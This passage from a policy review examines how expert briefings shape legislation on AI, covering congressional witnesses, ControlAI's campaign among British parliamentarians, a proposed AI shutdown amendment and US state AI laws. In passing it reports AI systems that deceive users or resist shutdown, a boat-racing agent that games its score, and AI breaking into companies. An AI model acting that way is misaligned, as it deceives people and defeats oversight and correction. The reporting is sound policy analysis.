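
All three measures supported the theory. Academics made up a larger share of witnesses when a hearing was unusual, and a smaller share when its vocabulary was well established. The reverse was true of think tanks and federal agencies. Dye used a statistical model to approximate a comparison between hearings of the same committee, topic and Congress, and also accounted for the type of hearing and the chair's party.

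The effect is modest. Dye estimates that a shift from a fairly familiar hearing to a fairly unusual one (from 0.30 to 0.62 in semantic distance) raises the academic share by about six percentage points. But his illustrations use the House Science Committee, where academics are common. Academics appear at only 21% of all hearings and make up 18% of the witnesses when they do, so their average share is about 4%. The same shift would raise that share to about 5.5%. The decline for think tanks is smaller, about 0.001 percentage points for each new word.

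The explanation is less certain because new problems are often technical. A hearing on gene editing introduces new words, but it also needs someone who understands genetics, even if the subject is no longer politically new. Dye's 20 broad topics cannot fully separate novelty from technical difficulty. Longer summaries also have more room for new words, and he does not list summary length among his controls.

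Still, the theory is consistent with two results from other methods. State offices engaged more with the AI emails if their state had passed no AI law, and legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin said that research mattered most before they had taken a position. Dye expects academics to keep their advantage for longer in state legislatures, which have fewer competing experts, but he leaves that for others to test.

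AI safety groups do not fit neatly into Dye's categories. Like think tanks, they depend on donors, but their donors funded work on catastrophic risk long before most legislators had heard of it. The groups may therefore have had the early advantage that Dye attributes to academics, but without a university's reputation to protect them.

### Who testified about AI

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Her list of witnesses allows a rough check of Dye's theory. The table groups the 17 people who testified at the first five hearings by their main employer at the time, and compares them with all congressional witnesses from 1960 to 2018. The comparison figures come from *How Are Politicians Informed?*, in which Ban, Park and You classified 755,540 witnesses.

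| Employer | Witnesses at five AI hearings | Share | Share at all hearings, 1960–2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology companies | 8 | 47% | 9% (all corporations) |
| Universities and research institutes | 5 | 29% | 8% (includes think tanks) |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 | 18% | No matching category |
| State government | 1 | 6% | 11% (includes local government) |
| Federal agencies | 0 | 0% | 25% |

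Dye would predict the high share of academics and the absence of federal officials for a new subject. His theory does not cover the eight company witnesses, who had built the technology and so had expertise before Congress asked for it. None of the 17 witnesses came from a campaign group working on AI safety. The sixth hearing was for insiders, and its four witnesses included Helen Toner of Georgetown University and the former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell.

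The sample is a handful of hearings before one subcommittee, and a witness's employer is an imperfect guide to what the witness said. Leach also counts two of the five academics, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as partly from industry, which would bring the industry total to ten of the 17 witnesses. Yet Bengio is one of the best-known voices warning about catastrophic risk, and he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

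Leach argues that senators adopted the industry's view of AI as beneficial and inevitable, often without its qualifications. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Altman may have influenced Blumenthal, though the idea was not new. Leach also cites an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle. Senator Cory Booker had already used the same image at the first hearing, however, and both men may have been repeating a cliché.

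### Whether staff replace outside experts

Congress can get expertise from inside or outside government. If internal experts substitute for outside ones, committees should seek more outside help when Congress cuts its internal experts. Congress made such a cut in 1995, when a new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, its in-house source of advice on science and technology.

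Ban and colleagues measured how the number of technical and scientific witnesses changed after the cut, comparing committees that had relied heavily on information produced within Congress with committees that had not. This comparison helps to remove the effect of anything that influenced all committees equally, such as the change of majority. The committees that had relied most on internal information invited far fewer such witnesses afterwards. In-house experts seem to have been helping committees work out whom to ask.

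This is the best evidence in these studies that capacity increases the use of outside experts, though it does not come from a randomized experiment. The same majority also cut the number of subcommittees, which may have affected some committees more than others. Still, the result supports the view that a well-staffed legislature is more receptive to outside experts, at least in giving them a hearing.

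The preprint *Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry* (2026) examines the related question of whether Congress relies less on federal agencies when its own staff capacity is greater. It covers 20 policy areas from 1973 to 2016. In quiet periods, agencies had a greater presence when congressional capacity was greater, so the two complemented each other. Agencies replaced congressional capacity only during sudden bursts of attention when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. During those bursts, the agencies with the most policymaking capacity gained disproportionate access.

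AI arguably met both conditions in 2025 and 2026, when it drew a burst of attention under a Republican president and Congress. Outside briefers may therefore have faced more competition from federal agencies than the quiet-period result suggests. This is a guess, because the preprint examines agencies, not think tanks or campaigners. However, Ban and colleagues similarly found that committees invited relatively more federal officials under unified government, and more researchers when the other party held the presidency.

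Universities, think tanks and federal officials made up a larger share of witnesses at hearings with no bill attached, when committees were exploring a subject. Once there was a specific bill, committees turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose support or opposition could decide whether it passed. An AI safety expert who waits for a bill may therefore find that the committee wants to know who supports or opposes it.

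### Evidence in speeches and success in lawmaking

Legislators who use evidence may also be better at passing laws. *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia, 2026) scores floor speeches by how far they rely on evidence rather than intuition. The scores combine three language models' ratings of short passages on both qualities with a measure of how closely each passage's meaning matches sets of words associated with evidence and intuition. The paper then compares members' scores with their legislative effectiveness, a standard measure based on how many bills a member introduces, how far the bills advance and how important they are.

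The correlation between evidence-oriented speech and effectiveness was 0.14, so differences in such speech account for about 2% of the variation in effectiveness. The association remained after the researchers controlled for party, seniority, committee positions, leadership, subject matter and how much each member spoke. More ideologically extreme members used less evidence-oriented language. Members who used more of it on the floor also tended to use more of it on Twitter, so using it seems to be partly a personal habit.

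Aroyehun and colleagues suggest that such language may signal competence and help members with different views work together. The influence could also run the other way, since a member whose bill has reached the floor needs facts and figures to explain what it does. The score measures style rather than accuracy, so a speech full of wrong statistics could score well.

This correlation cannot establish whether giving legislators evidence makes them more effective, which is the important question for briefers. The randomized trial that paired researchers with congressional offices came closer to testing this, but its reported results are about the wording of bills, not whether they became law.

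## Records from a campaign that briefed British parliamentarians

The fullest record of briefings on catastrophic risk comes from the campaign group ControlAI. Its staff and allies wrote most of the record, and unlike Zelizer in his experiment with veterans' bills, ControlAI did not assign legislators to briefings at random. But the record covers one campaign from its first emails in 2024 to a bill in the House of Commons in 2026, and none of the experiments followed a briefing that far.

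### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. García Martínez began by looking for members with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, and cold outreach worked better than she had expected. She kept writing to people who did not reply, because getting an answer often depended on being at the top of the inbox that day, and some members thanked her for persisting. At the end of each meeting, she tried to get the name of a colleague who might be interested. lgonza lists the stages as outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. About three of the group's 9 to 15 employees did this work in the UK.

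Members sign a statement of three short paragraphs. The first cites the warning that AI scientists and company heads gave about extinction, which García Martínez also uses to open her briefings. The second contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". In the third, the signatories ask the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

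That promise comes from the Labour Party's manifesto. A Labour writer complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the government had still not introduced a bill more than a year after taking office. lgonza classes ControlAI's request as demanding, but a Labour MP who signed was asking for something the party had already promised voters.

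ControlAI also gives the public a tool for writing to legislators. Its UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

### Who attended and what surprised them

García Martínez's first account covers just over 70 parliamentarians whom she briefed up to mid-May 2025. Her second account includes them and covers 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026. Of these, 126 were with a parliamentarian and 14 were with staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

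In Washington, by contrast, Orpheus mostly met aides. One likely reason for the difference is that British members have few aides to send. García Martínez reports that some peers have no dedicated staff.

About 80 to 85% of the first group were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used chatbots occasionally, for tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Members were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to. Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. Members are probably harder to surprise now, after a summer of news about AI systems breaking into real companies.

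García Martínez had expected Labour and Conservative meetings to feel quite different, but they did not. She noticed the effect of members' technical knowledge, family ties to the industry, seniority, and past work on related legislation or on problems that need wide cooperation, such as environmental issues. She does not explain why past work mattered, but a member who has worked on climate policy has presumably already heard the argument that companies or countries may race towards an outcome none of them wants.

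These are impressions of how meetings went. García Martínez gives no signing rates by party, background or seniority, and members who thought the subject absurd could have declined to meet her. The finding is therefore weak evidence of whether party would matter in a vote.

Members also wanted to know what to do next. García Martínez contrasts superintelligence with a poor bus service, a local problem that members know how to pursue. No single member can change the course of AI development, so a briefing that only describes the danger can leave them discouraged. Signing gives them something to do straight away, though few other actions would be easier.

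### The word "extinction"

When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits that at times she believed them. But by February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement.

It is less clear that legislators are willing to warn of extinction themselves. The sentence that mentions extinction reports what scientists and executives have said, so a member can sign it without holding any view on how likely extinction is. lgonza describes the signatories as recognising the risk of extinction, but the wording does not commit them to that. ControlAI has not published a comparison with a milder text, so it is unclear whether the word "extinction" put off many members or hardly any.

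The statement does not call for a ban on superintelligence, so signing it does not by itself show support for one. García Martínez says the group turned to prohibition later, as members came to understand the issue.

### Why the success rate is not 125 out of 160

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. lgonza puts the conversion rate at about 48.5%, lower than the 78% obtained by dividing 125 signatories by 160 meetings.

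The two figures differ because they count different people. The 125 include members who signed by email, or in person before their meeting had started. The 48.5% leaves them out and covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when they were briefed. lgonza does not give the number of such politicians, but the published rate allows a rough estimate of how many signatures came from briefings:

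| Assumed number of members briefed who were not yet supporters | Signatures at 48.5% | Signatures left over from the 125 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 160 | 78 | 47 |
| 140 | 68 | 57 |
| 120 | 58 | 67 |

On these assumptions, between a third and just over half of the signatories were not persuaded in a briefing. Only a handful of them signed because of emails from constituents. The others may have signed because a colleague had, or because they already agreed.

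The rate also seems to have risen. In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. If that means 23 of the first 70, and 78 of the first 160 had signed a year later, then 55 of the last 90 signed, or 61%. The group may have become better at briefing, and it may also have been meeting friendlier people, since by then supporters were introducing their colleagues. The two rates may not use the same definition, and some of the first 70 could have signed months after their meeting.

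lgonza also puts ControlAI's reach at 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which looks like a mistake. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the two Westminster houses alone, but the 125 signatories include 32 members of devolved legislatures. The 93 Westminster signatories are about 6.6% of 1,400. If the roughly 280 devolved members are added to the total, the 125 signatories make up about 7.4%.

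### Self-selection and the missing control group

Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, writes that the group began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. If it contacted all nearly 1,700 members of the five chambers, only about a tenth took a meeting. The 48.5% describes members who were willing to spend 45 minutes on the subject, and those who ignored the emails would probably sign less often. Zelizer's results do not have this problem, because every legislator he approached agreed to see him.

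The campaign also had no control group. At the launch, only one sitting legislator anywhere, US Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. It is safe to assume that few British members would have signed one without being asked. It is unclear whether the briefing added much to the request, since dozens of members signed without being persuaded in a meeting.

ControlAI could fairly easily test whether its briefings lead members to sign the statement. It could send the statement to 400 members it has never approached, offer a briefing to a random half, and count the signatures in each half, including those of members who declined the briefing. Similar rates in the two halves would suggest that the briefings add few signatures, and that the three policy advisers could hold far fewer meetings.

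### What a signature shows about understanding

García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a member understands the issue and cares about it. A stance commits the member publicly, but it is weaker evidence of understanding. A member who signed before the meeting started did so without having learned anything from it, and some supporters already knew the subject, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, whom ControlAI lists as a supporter on its website.

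García Martínez's own history of the campaign suggests that members took cues from one another. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because signing seemed risky and there were no other names to cite. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50, with each briefing adding a little. After that, existing supporters made introductions, and members found it easier to join when colleagues they trusted already had. Later signatures are therefore weaker evidence than early ones of what a member thinks about superintelligence.

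She also writes that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but growth in signatures later slowed. The total rose from about two dozen in May 2025 to more than 100 in December, roughly 11 a month, and then by about five a month until May 2026. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the total as more than 125. The campaign may have run short of easily persuaded members, or its staff may have moved on to debates and legislation.

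Supporters' own words are more informative. Ahmed interviewed Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who was leading the campaign for ControlAI. She described superintelligence as a possible existential threat and called for global regulation. But she also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development, and she counted serious investment in British AI capabilities as part of success. A group that wants to stop superintelligence and a peer who wants more British AI can both support the same statement because it praises specialised AI and doesn't specify what the government should fund.

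### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns and concluded that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest pace in the set. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI commented on the draft and supplied some of the figures. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

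Two of the eight campaigns did not recruit parliamentarians at all. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors. A third, the anti-poverty charity Results UK, counts members of parliamentary groups over 40 years. The other five can be compared on MPs alone:

| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month | Parliamentary staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
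| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 192 | 66 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | about 50 | 36 | 1.4 | 0.5–2, informal |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 180 | 0.7 | 3–5 |

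By this measure ControlAI ranks in the middle. With peers and devolved members included, it added nearly eight names a month, compared with fewer than four for Zero Hour. Counting them is a fair way to measure support, but MPs can amend or block a government bill more easily than peers or devolved members can.

ControlAI had some disadvantages that the rates do not show. Most people already accepted climate change when Friends of the Earth began its campaign, and 61% of the public already wanted an EU referendum. The Big Ask also only asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a formal expression of opinion that the Commons rarely debates. On the other hand, lgonza chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so the comparison leaves out small groups that wrote to every MP without success.

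The speed of recruitment may not predict much about a campaign's results. The Big Ask helped produce the Climate Change Act within about three and a half years, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum, but ControlAI has not produced a law. lgonza still judges ControlAI's outreach to be among the most cost-effective ways of reducing extinction risk. The post compares staff numbers but not budgets, and it does not estimate how much a signature reduces the risk.

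### Whom ministers were meeting

While ControlAI was briefing backbenchers, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry or its allies and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza's count from official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, accounted for 314 of the 530, or about five a week. In the department's AI meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined.

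lgonza points out that this compares two different kinds of access. Ministers are supposed to meet the industries they oversee, and nobody has to disclose meetings with ordinary MPs, so companies may have briefed many backbenchers as well. Even so, the count helps to explain why signatures have been slow to change the law. ControlAI had won most of its support from members who do not decide which bills get time.

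### Debates in Parliament

lgonza credits ControlAI with having "spearheaded" two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In the first, on 8 January, one peer cited an estimate by the chief executive of Anthropic that AI has a 10 to 25% chance of destroying humanity. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, the peer then recommended the film *Ex Machina* to anyone who thinks people could simply pull the plug. Briefers who want members to repeat their arguments cannot choose which ones they repeat, or what they add.

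Lord Hunt opened the second debate, on 29 January. In the transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he stresses that he is no Luddite and asks for safeguards and an international agreement. His later *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* argues for a pause and names ControlAI among the organizations that had demanded a prohibition.

Three days before Hunt's debate, a minister told the Lords that the government believed the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated at the point of use. Under that approach, a health regulator would oversee AI in hospitals, for instance, and companies would face few rules on what they build. The minister's reply is also on Westminster Brief.

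Other groups besides ControlAI also helped members prepare. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) records an MP opening a debate on AI in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, by thanking two people from PauseAI and a writer who had written a book on superintelligence. Because several groups were giving members similar warnings, it is hard to say which group caused any one speech.

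### NC12 and emergency shutdown powers

The amendment Alex Sobel tabled in March 2026 was new clause 12 (NC12) to a government cyber security bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the full text. The shutdown power would have covered whole data centres as well as AI systems. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of using it, and operators could have challenged some enforcement action in the High Court. Data centres would also have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills.

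The definition of an emergency was narrower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. An AI system had to have caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer networks, and the compromise had to pose a catastrophic risk. The system also had to be available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model that a company was still testing in private would apparently not have qualified, although campaigners worry most about such models.

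ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents the clause as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence, but the clause itself does less than that. It required a report every six months on possible causes of emergencies, among them AI systems that could escape human oversight, "including systems described as" superintelligent AI. Ministers would have had to write about the subject regularly, but the clause would not have restricted anyone from building such a system.

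The Commons debated NC12 with a large group of other amendments on 16 June 2026. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists three votes that day, none of them on NC12. The government won all three. A new clause that nobody puts to a vote normally lapses, so the bill almost certainly left the Commons without NC12.

By August the bill was in committee in the Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment by Baroness Kidron to find out whether the bill covers chatbots. Peers could still propose shutdown powers again, in this bill or another.

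### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel went further on 8 September 2026, when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill and had been inviting any willing parliamentarian to table it. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal penalties for developing such systems, provide for monitoring of the technologies that lead to them, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It would apply to AI that could seriously damage national security because it can displace or get around human authorities. Since that definition depends on capabilities, a regulator would need to judge what a system could do before anyone finished building it.

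Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). By May, 93 Westminster members had signed the milder statement. Some may have been unwilling to support a ban, though there were also only days to collect signatures for the letter.

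*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to support a ban and was still "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

A backbencher's bill has little chance of becoming law without government support. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech but no guaranteed time for the later stages. The Commons considers most such bills on a few Fridays, and once debating time runs out, a single member can block a bill by calling "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) shows members doing this to one bill after another, including one on hospice funding.

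An earlier AI bill got further but still failed. Lord Holmes introduced it in the Lords in November 2023, and it reached its third reading there in May 2024 but never got to the Commons, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023). He reintroduced it in March 2025, and Westminster Brief lists no progress beyond the first reading.

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November, and there is no sign that it has advanced. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often propose such bills to raise awareness. By that standard, Sobel's bill may have been worth the effort.

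Sobel has gone through more stages of uptake than any other known supporter. He signed the statement, tabled an amendment, argued for action in the press and introduced a bill. García Martínez does not describe Sobel's first contact with the group, so it is not known how much of this began with a briefing.

The government's language did change in the autumn. On 19 November Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru led the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

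ControlAI had been asking for international action for two years, but Burnham gave another reason. He quoted a letter he had received the day before from the government's AI Security Institute, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. Byrne, the MP who questioned him, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the prime minister had picked up many principles from a recent report by Byrne's committee. Lake and Berger both cited the summer's security incidents. The campaign may have prepared members to take such news seriously, but the news would probably have influenced the government somewhat without it.

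### Hearings in Canada

ControlAI has tried the same method in Canada, where one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Miotti writes that this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. He testified, as did a colleague and several well-known AI safety advocates, including Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy.

The dates make the claim hard to assess. Going by lgonza's figures, the Canadian briefings began around August 2025. The House of Commons ethics committee adopted the motion for its study on 17 September, according to its *Evidence* (2026). By then the employee could have met only a small share of the 100. The study also covers the challenges of AI in general. On 26 January 2026 the committee heard from Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, whose own group, AI Governance and Safety Canada, works on the same subject. ControlAI may have had more influence on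 the choice of witnesses than on the decision to hold hearings.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, which goes further than what British supporters signed. Its short list of named supporters includes Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois. One signature can therefore represent a whole party, most of whose members may never have attended a briefing.

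insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026) describes a Canadian government bill from June that would make chatbot companies act responsibly towards their users. Tessari L'Allié welcomed the bill, but it does not address superintelligence.

### Objections and the group's replies

Most of the recorded criticism of ControlAI's message comes from members García Martínez briefed, and she chose which objections to report. Some suspected that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She answers that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give the same warning, and that some employees have risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This is a good reply to the charge of hype, although sincere people can still be wrong about the risk.

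One member was confident that a company's board would stop any unacceptable project. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, which few people would claim. Other members were defeatist, and asked how anyone could control superintelligence when governments cannot keep videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez replies that this is a reason to act before the technology exists. Her reply addresses timing but not competence, since a government that cannot enforce rules on websites may also struggle to enforce a ban on AI research.

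Another objection is that talk of extinction damages a briefer's credibility, as one US lawmaker has argued about extreme predictions. García Martínez replies partly on moral grounds, since she believes that softening the message to please someone is dishonest. She also believes that members will notice if a group tells different stories to different parties, and she points to the signatures. But those come from people who stayed in contact, and a member who found the message ridiculous would most likely have been polite and never replied again.

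She says that when critics object to a message, the more she cares about it, the more evidence she needs before she will change it. That kept the campaign from acting on a confident but mistaken prediction about the word "extinction", but it could equally lead the campaign to keep a message that was failing. About half of the members ControlAI briefed did not sign, and asking them why would be a good way to find out whether the message was failing.

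## Case studies of what expert advice changed in state AI laws

Case studies of US states take a law and look for the expert advice that shaped it. This isn't yet possible with ControlAI's records, which track briefings that have not so far been followed through to a law. The earliest case studies cover laws from 2019 to 2022 on AI in courts, hiring, insurance and policing, so they concern AI policy in general. The more recent laws in California and New York deal with catastrophic risk.

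Jacobson and colleagues identified six early laws that regulated AI and reconstructed the history of five of them from votes, speeches and testimony. They left out the sixth, from Alabama, because too few of its records were available.

### Idaho's bias test and the bail industry

Some courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican in Idaho's House of Representatives, proposed a bill that required proof that such software was free of bias.

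An association of criminal defence lawyers opposed the bill. Its representative argued that algorithmic bias was a theoretical problem, while the bail system was already unfair to people without money. There were also doubts about whether anyone could prove software to be unbiased. Supporters then concentrated on transparency, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. After a narrow vote in committee, Chaney dropped the bias test. The legislature unanimously passed a version that opened all documents about the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

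Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade group for companies that insure bail, was central to drafting and amending the bill. The industry wanted to regulate AI risk-assessment software because it makes it easier for courts to release more people without bail, which reduces the industry's income. Clayton told the committee that it could leave bias to academics, who could study the software once it was open.

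Academics' contributions are harder to identify. Jacobson and colleagues mention in a note that a computer science professor played a key role in the debate, but don't say what the professor changed. They say more about testimony from the ACLU, a civil liberties group, on a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. The testimony interested legislators who had opposed the bill, probably because the algorithms had failed in their own state government.

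The final law did less about bias than Chaney had first proposed, but a rule that overrides trade secrets is still a strong one.

### Illinois's hiring law

In 2019, Illinois became the first state to regulate AI in hiring. Its law requires employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. According to Jacobson and colleagues, the bill left the House labour committee with no debate and no witnesses. Their appendix lists three witnesses who registered support at a House hearing, two of them from the Chamber of Commerce, so "no witnesses" may mean only that nobody spoke.

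A legislature can evidently regulate AI without public expert testimony. Someone may have briefed the bill's sponsor in private, which a hearing record would not show.

Businesses had little reason to object, because a rule about notifying applicants implies that the state accepts the tools. One Democrat worried that employers would use the law as cover while doing nothing about discrimination. In 2021 the legislature went further and required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to a state agency if they relied only on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview. The new rule had no enforcement provisions, and one Republican defended it as a minimal burden, but a small group of Republicans voted against it. A unanimous vote for a mild disclosure rule is therefore weak evidence that the same legislators would accept a stricter one.

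### Two Colorado laws and six academics

Colorado offers the most suggestive evidence, though not proof, that academics can win votes across party lines. In 2021 its legislature required insurers to test their algorithms for unfair discrimination and report the results. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year the legislature restricted facial recognition in schools and law enforcement. Six academics spoke or submitted testimony, all in favour, and the bill won more Republican support, including from some vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

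There was no general election between the two votes, so a change of membership cannot explain much of the difference. But the bills differed in many other ways:

| | Insurance, 2021 | Facial recognition, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic witnesses | None | Six, all in favour |
| Witnesses opposed or seeking major changes | 14, from insurance and business | Two, from the security industry |
| Organizations using the technology | United against the bill | Divided |
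| Who faced the new rules | Private companies | Police and public schools |
| Main argument | Racial discrimination | Discrimination among several concerns |

Any of these differences could have moved Republican votes. Insurers are experienced lobbyists with customers in every district, while one of the two opponents in 2022 came from Clearview AI, a company founded in 2017 with little history of lobbying. An association of police chiefs also supported a pause on buying facial recognition, which may have reassured Republicans more than a professor's support could.

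The academics may also have testified because the bill covered something they could study. Researchers can test facial recognition software and publish its error rates, but they can rarely examine an insurer's private pricing model. If academics testify mostly on questions that research can settle, and those questions divide the parties less, bills with academic testimony would tend to get more Republican support even if the testimony influenced no one.

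Jacobson and colleagues treat the testimony as one of several explanations and say only that it "may provide clues". A better test would compare Republicans who heard the academics' testimony with Republicans who voted only on the floor, though it would still be imperfect because members have some choice over their committees.

### SB 1047 and the first California attempt

In February 2024 the California Assembly's privacy committee held its first informational hearing on AI since 2018 (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). Assembly members had already introduced more than 30 AI bills that year, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wanted them to understand the subject first. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the main kinds of machine learning using the example of sorting apples from tomatoes.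 She also showed them an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting points instead.

The boat race example appeared again in July 2025, in the same committee's staff analysis of a later AI bill. The staff cite a book for it, and many AI safety experts use the same example, so its reappearance is poor evidence that Nonnecke's briefing influenced the analysis.

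State senator Scott Wiener had introduced Senate Bill 1047 earlier that month. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a legislator's bill, which often means they proposed it or helped write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. AI safety advocates were therefore involved from the start and did much more than explain the risks to Wiener.

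The bill covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarizes the bill's requirements. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down before they began training. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance, and a new state board would have overseen the rules. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

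Prominent AI scientists disagreed about the bill, so a legislator who wanted to defer to experts would have had to choose which ones. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University argued that it would damage academic research and openly shared models.

Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on empirical evidence about where AI was heading.

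### The governor's working group

Newsom then asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to advise the state. Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics, thus helped lead the work that the bill's successor would draw on. Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Nonnecke reviewed the draft.

The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version followed in June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill but set out eight principles. It favoured requiring companies to publish information about their safety practices, with independent checks, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

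The report also addressed Newsom's demand for evidence. Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers should consider simulations, tests and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already occurred. One comparison was with tobacco companies, which knew of the dangers of smoking and concealed them. They also quoted AI companies' own documents, including one from April 2025 in which OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Like the company heads' signatures in ControlAI's briefings, such warnings have the advantage of coming from the companies themselves.

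### From the report to SB 53

Wiener already had another bill, SB 53, before the legislature. The version the Senate passed 37 to 0 in May 2025 dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. After the working group finished, Wiener added rules on transparency and incident reporting. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, this time with the Secure AI Project.

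Some provisions can be traced from the experts' text to the July version, which included amendments Wiener accepted in committee, and then to the law Newsom signed.

| | Working group, June 2025 | Bill, July 2025 | Law, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
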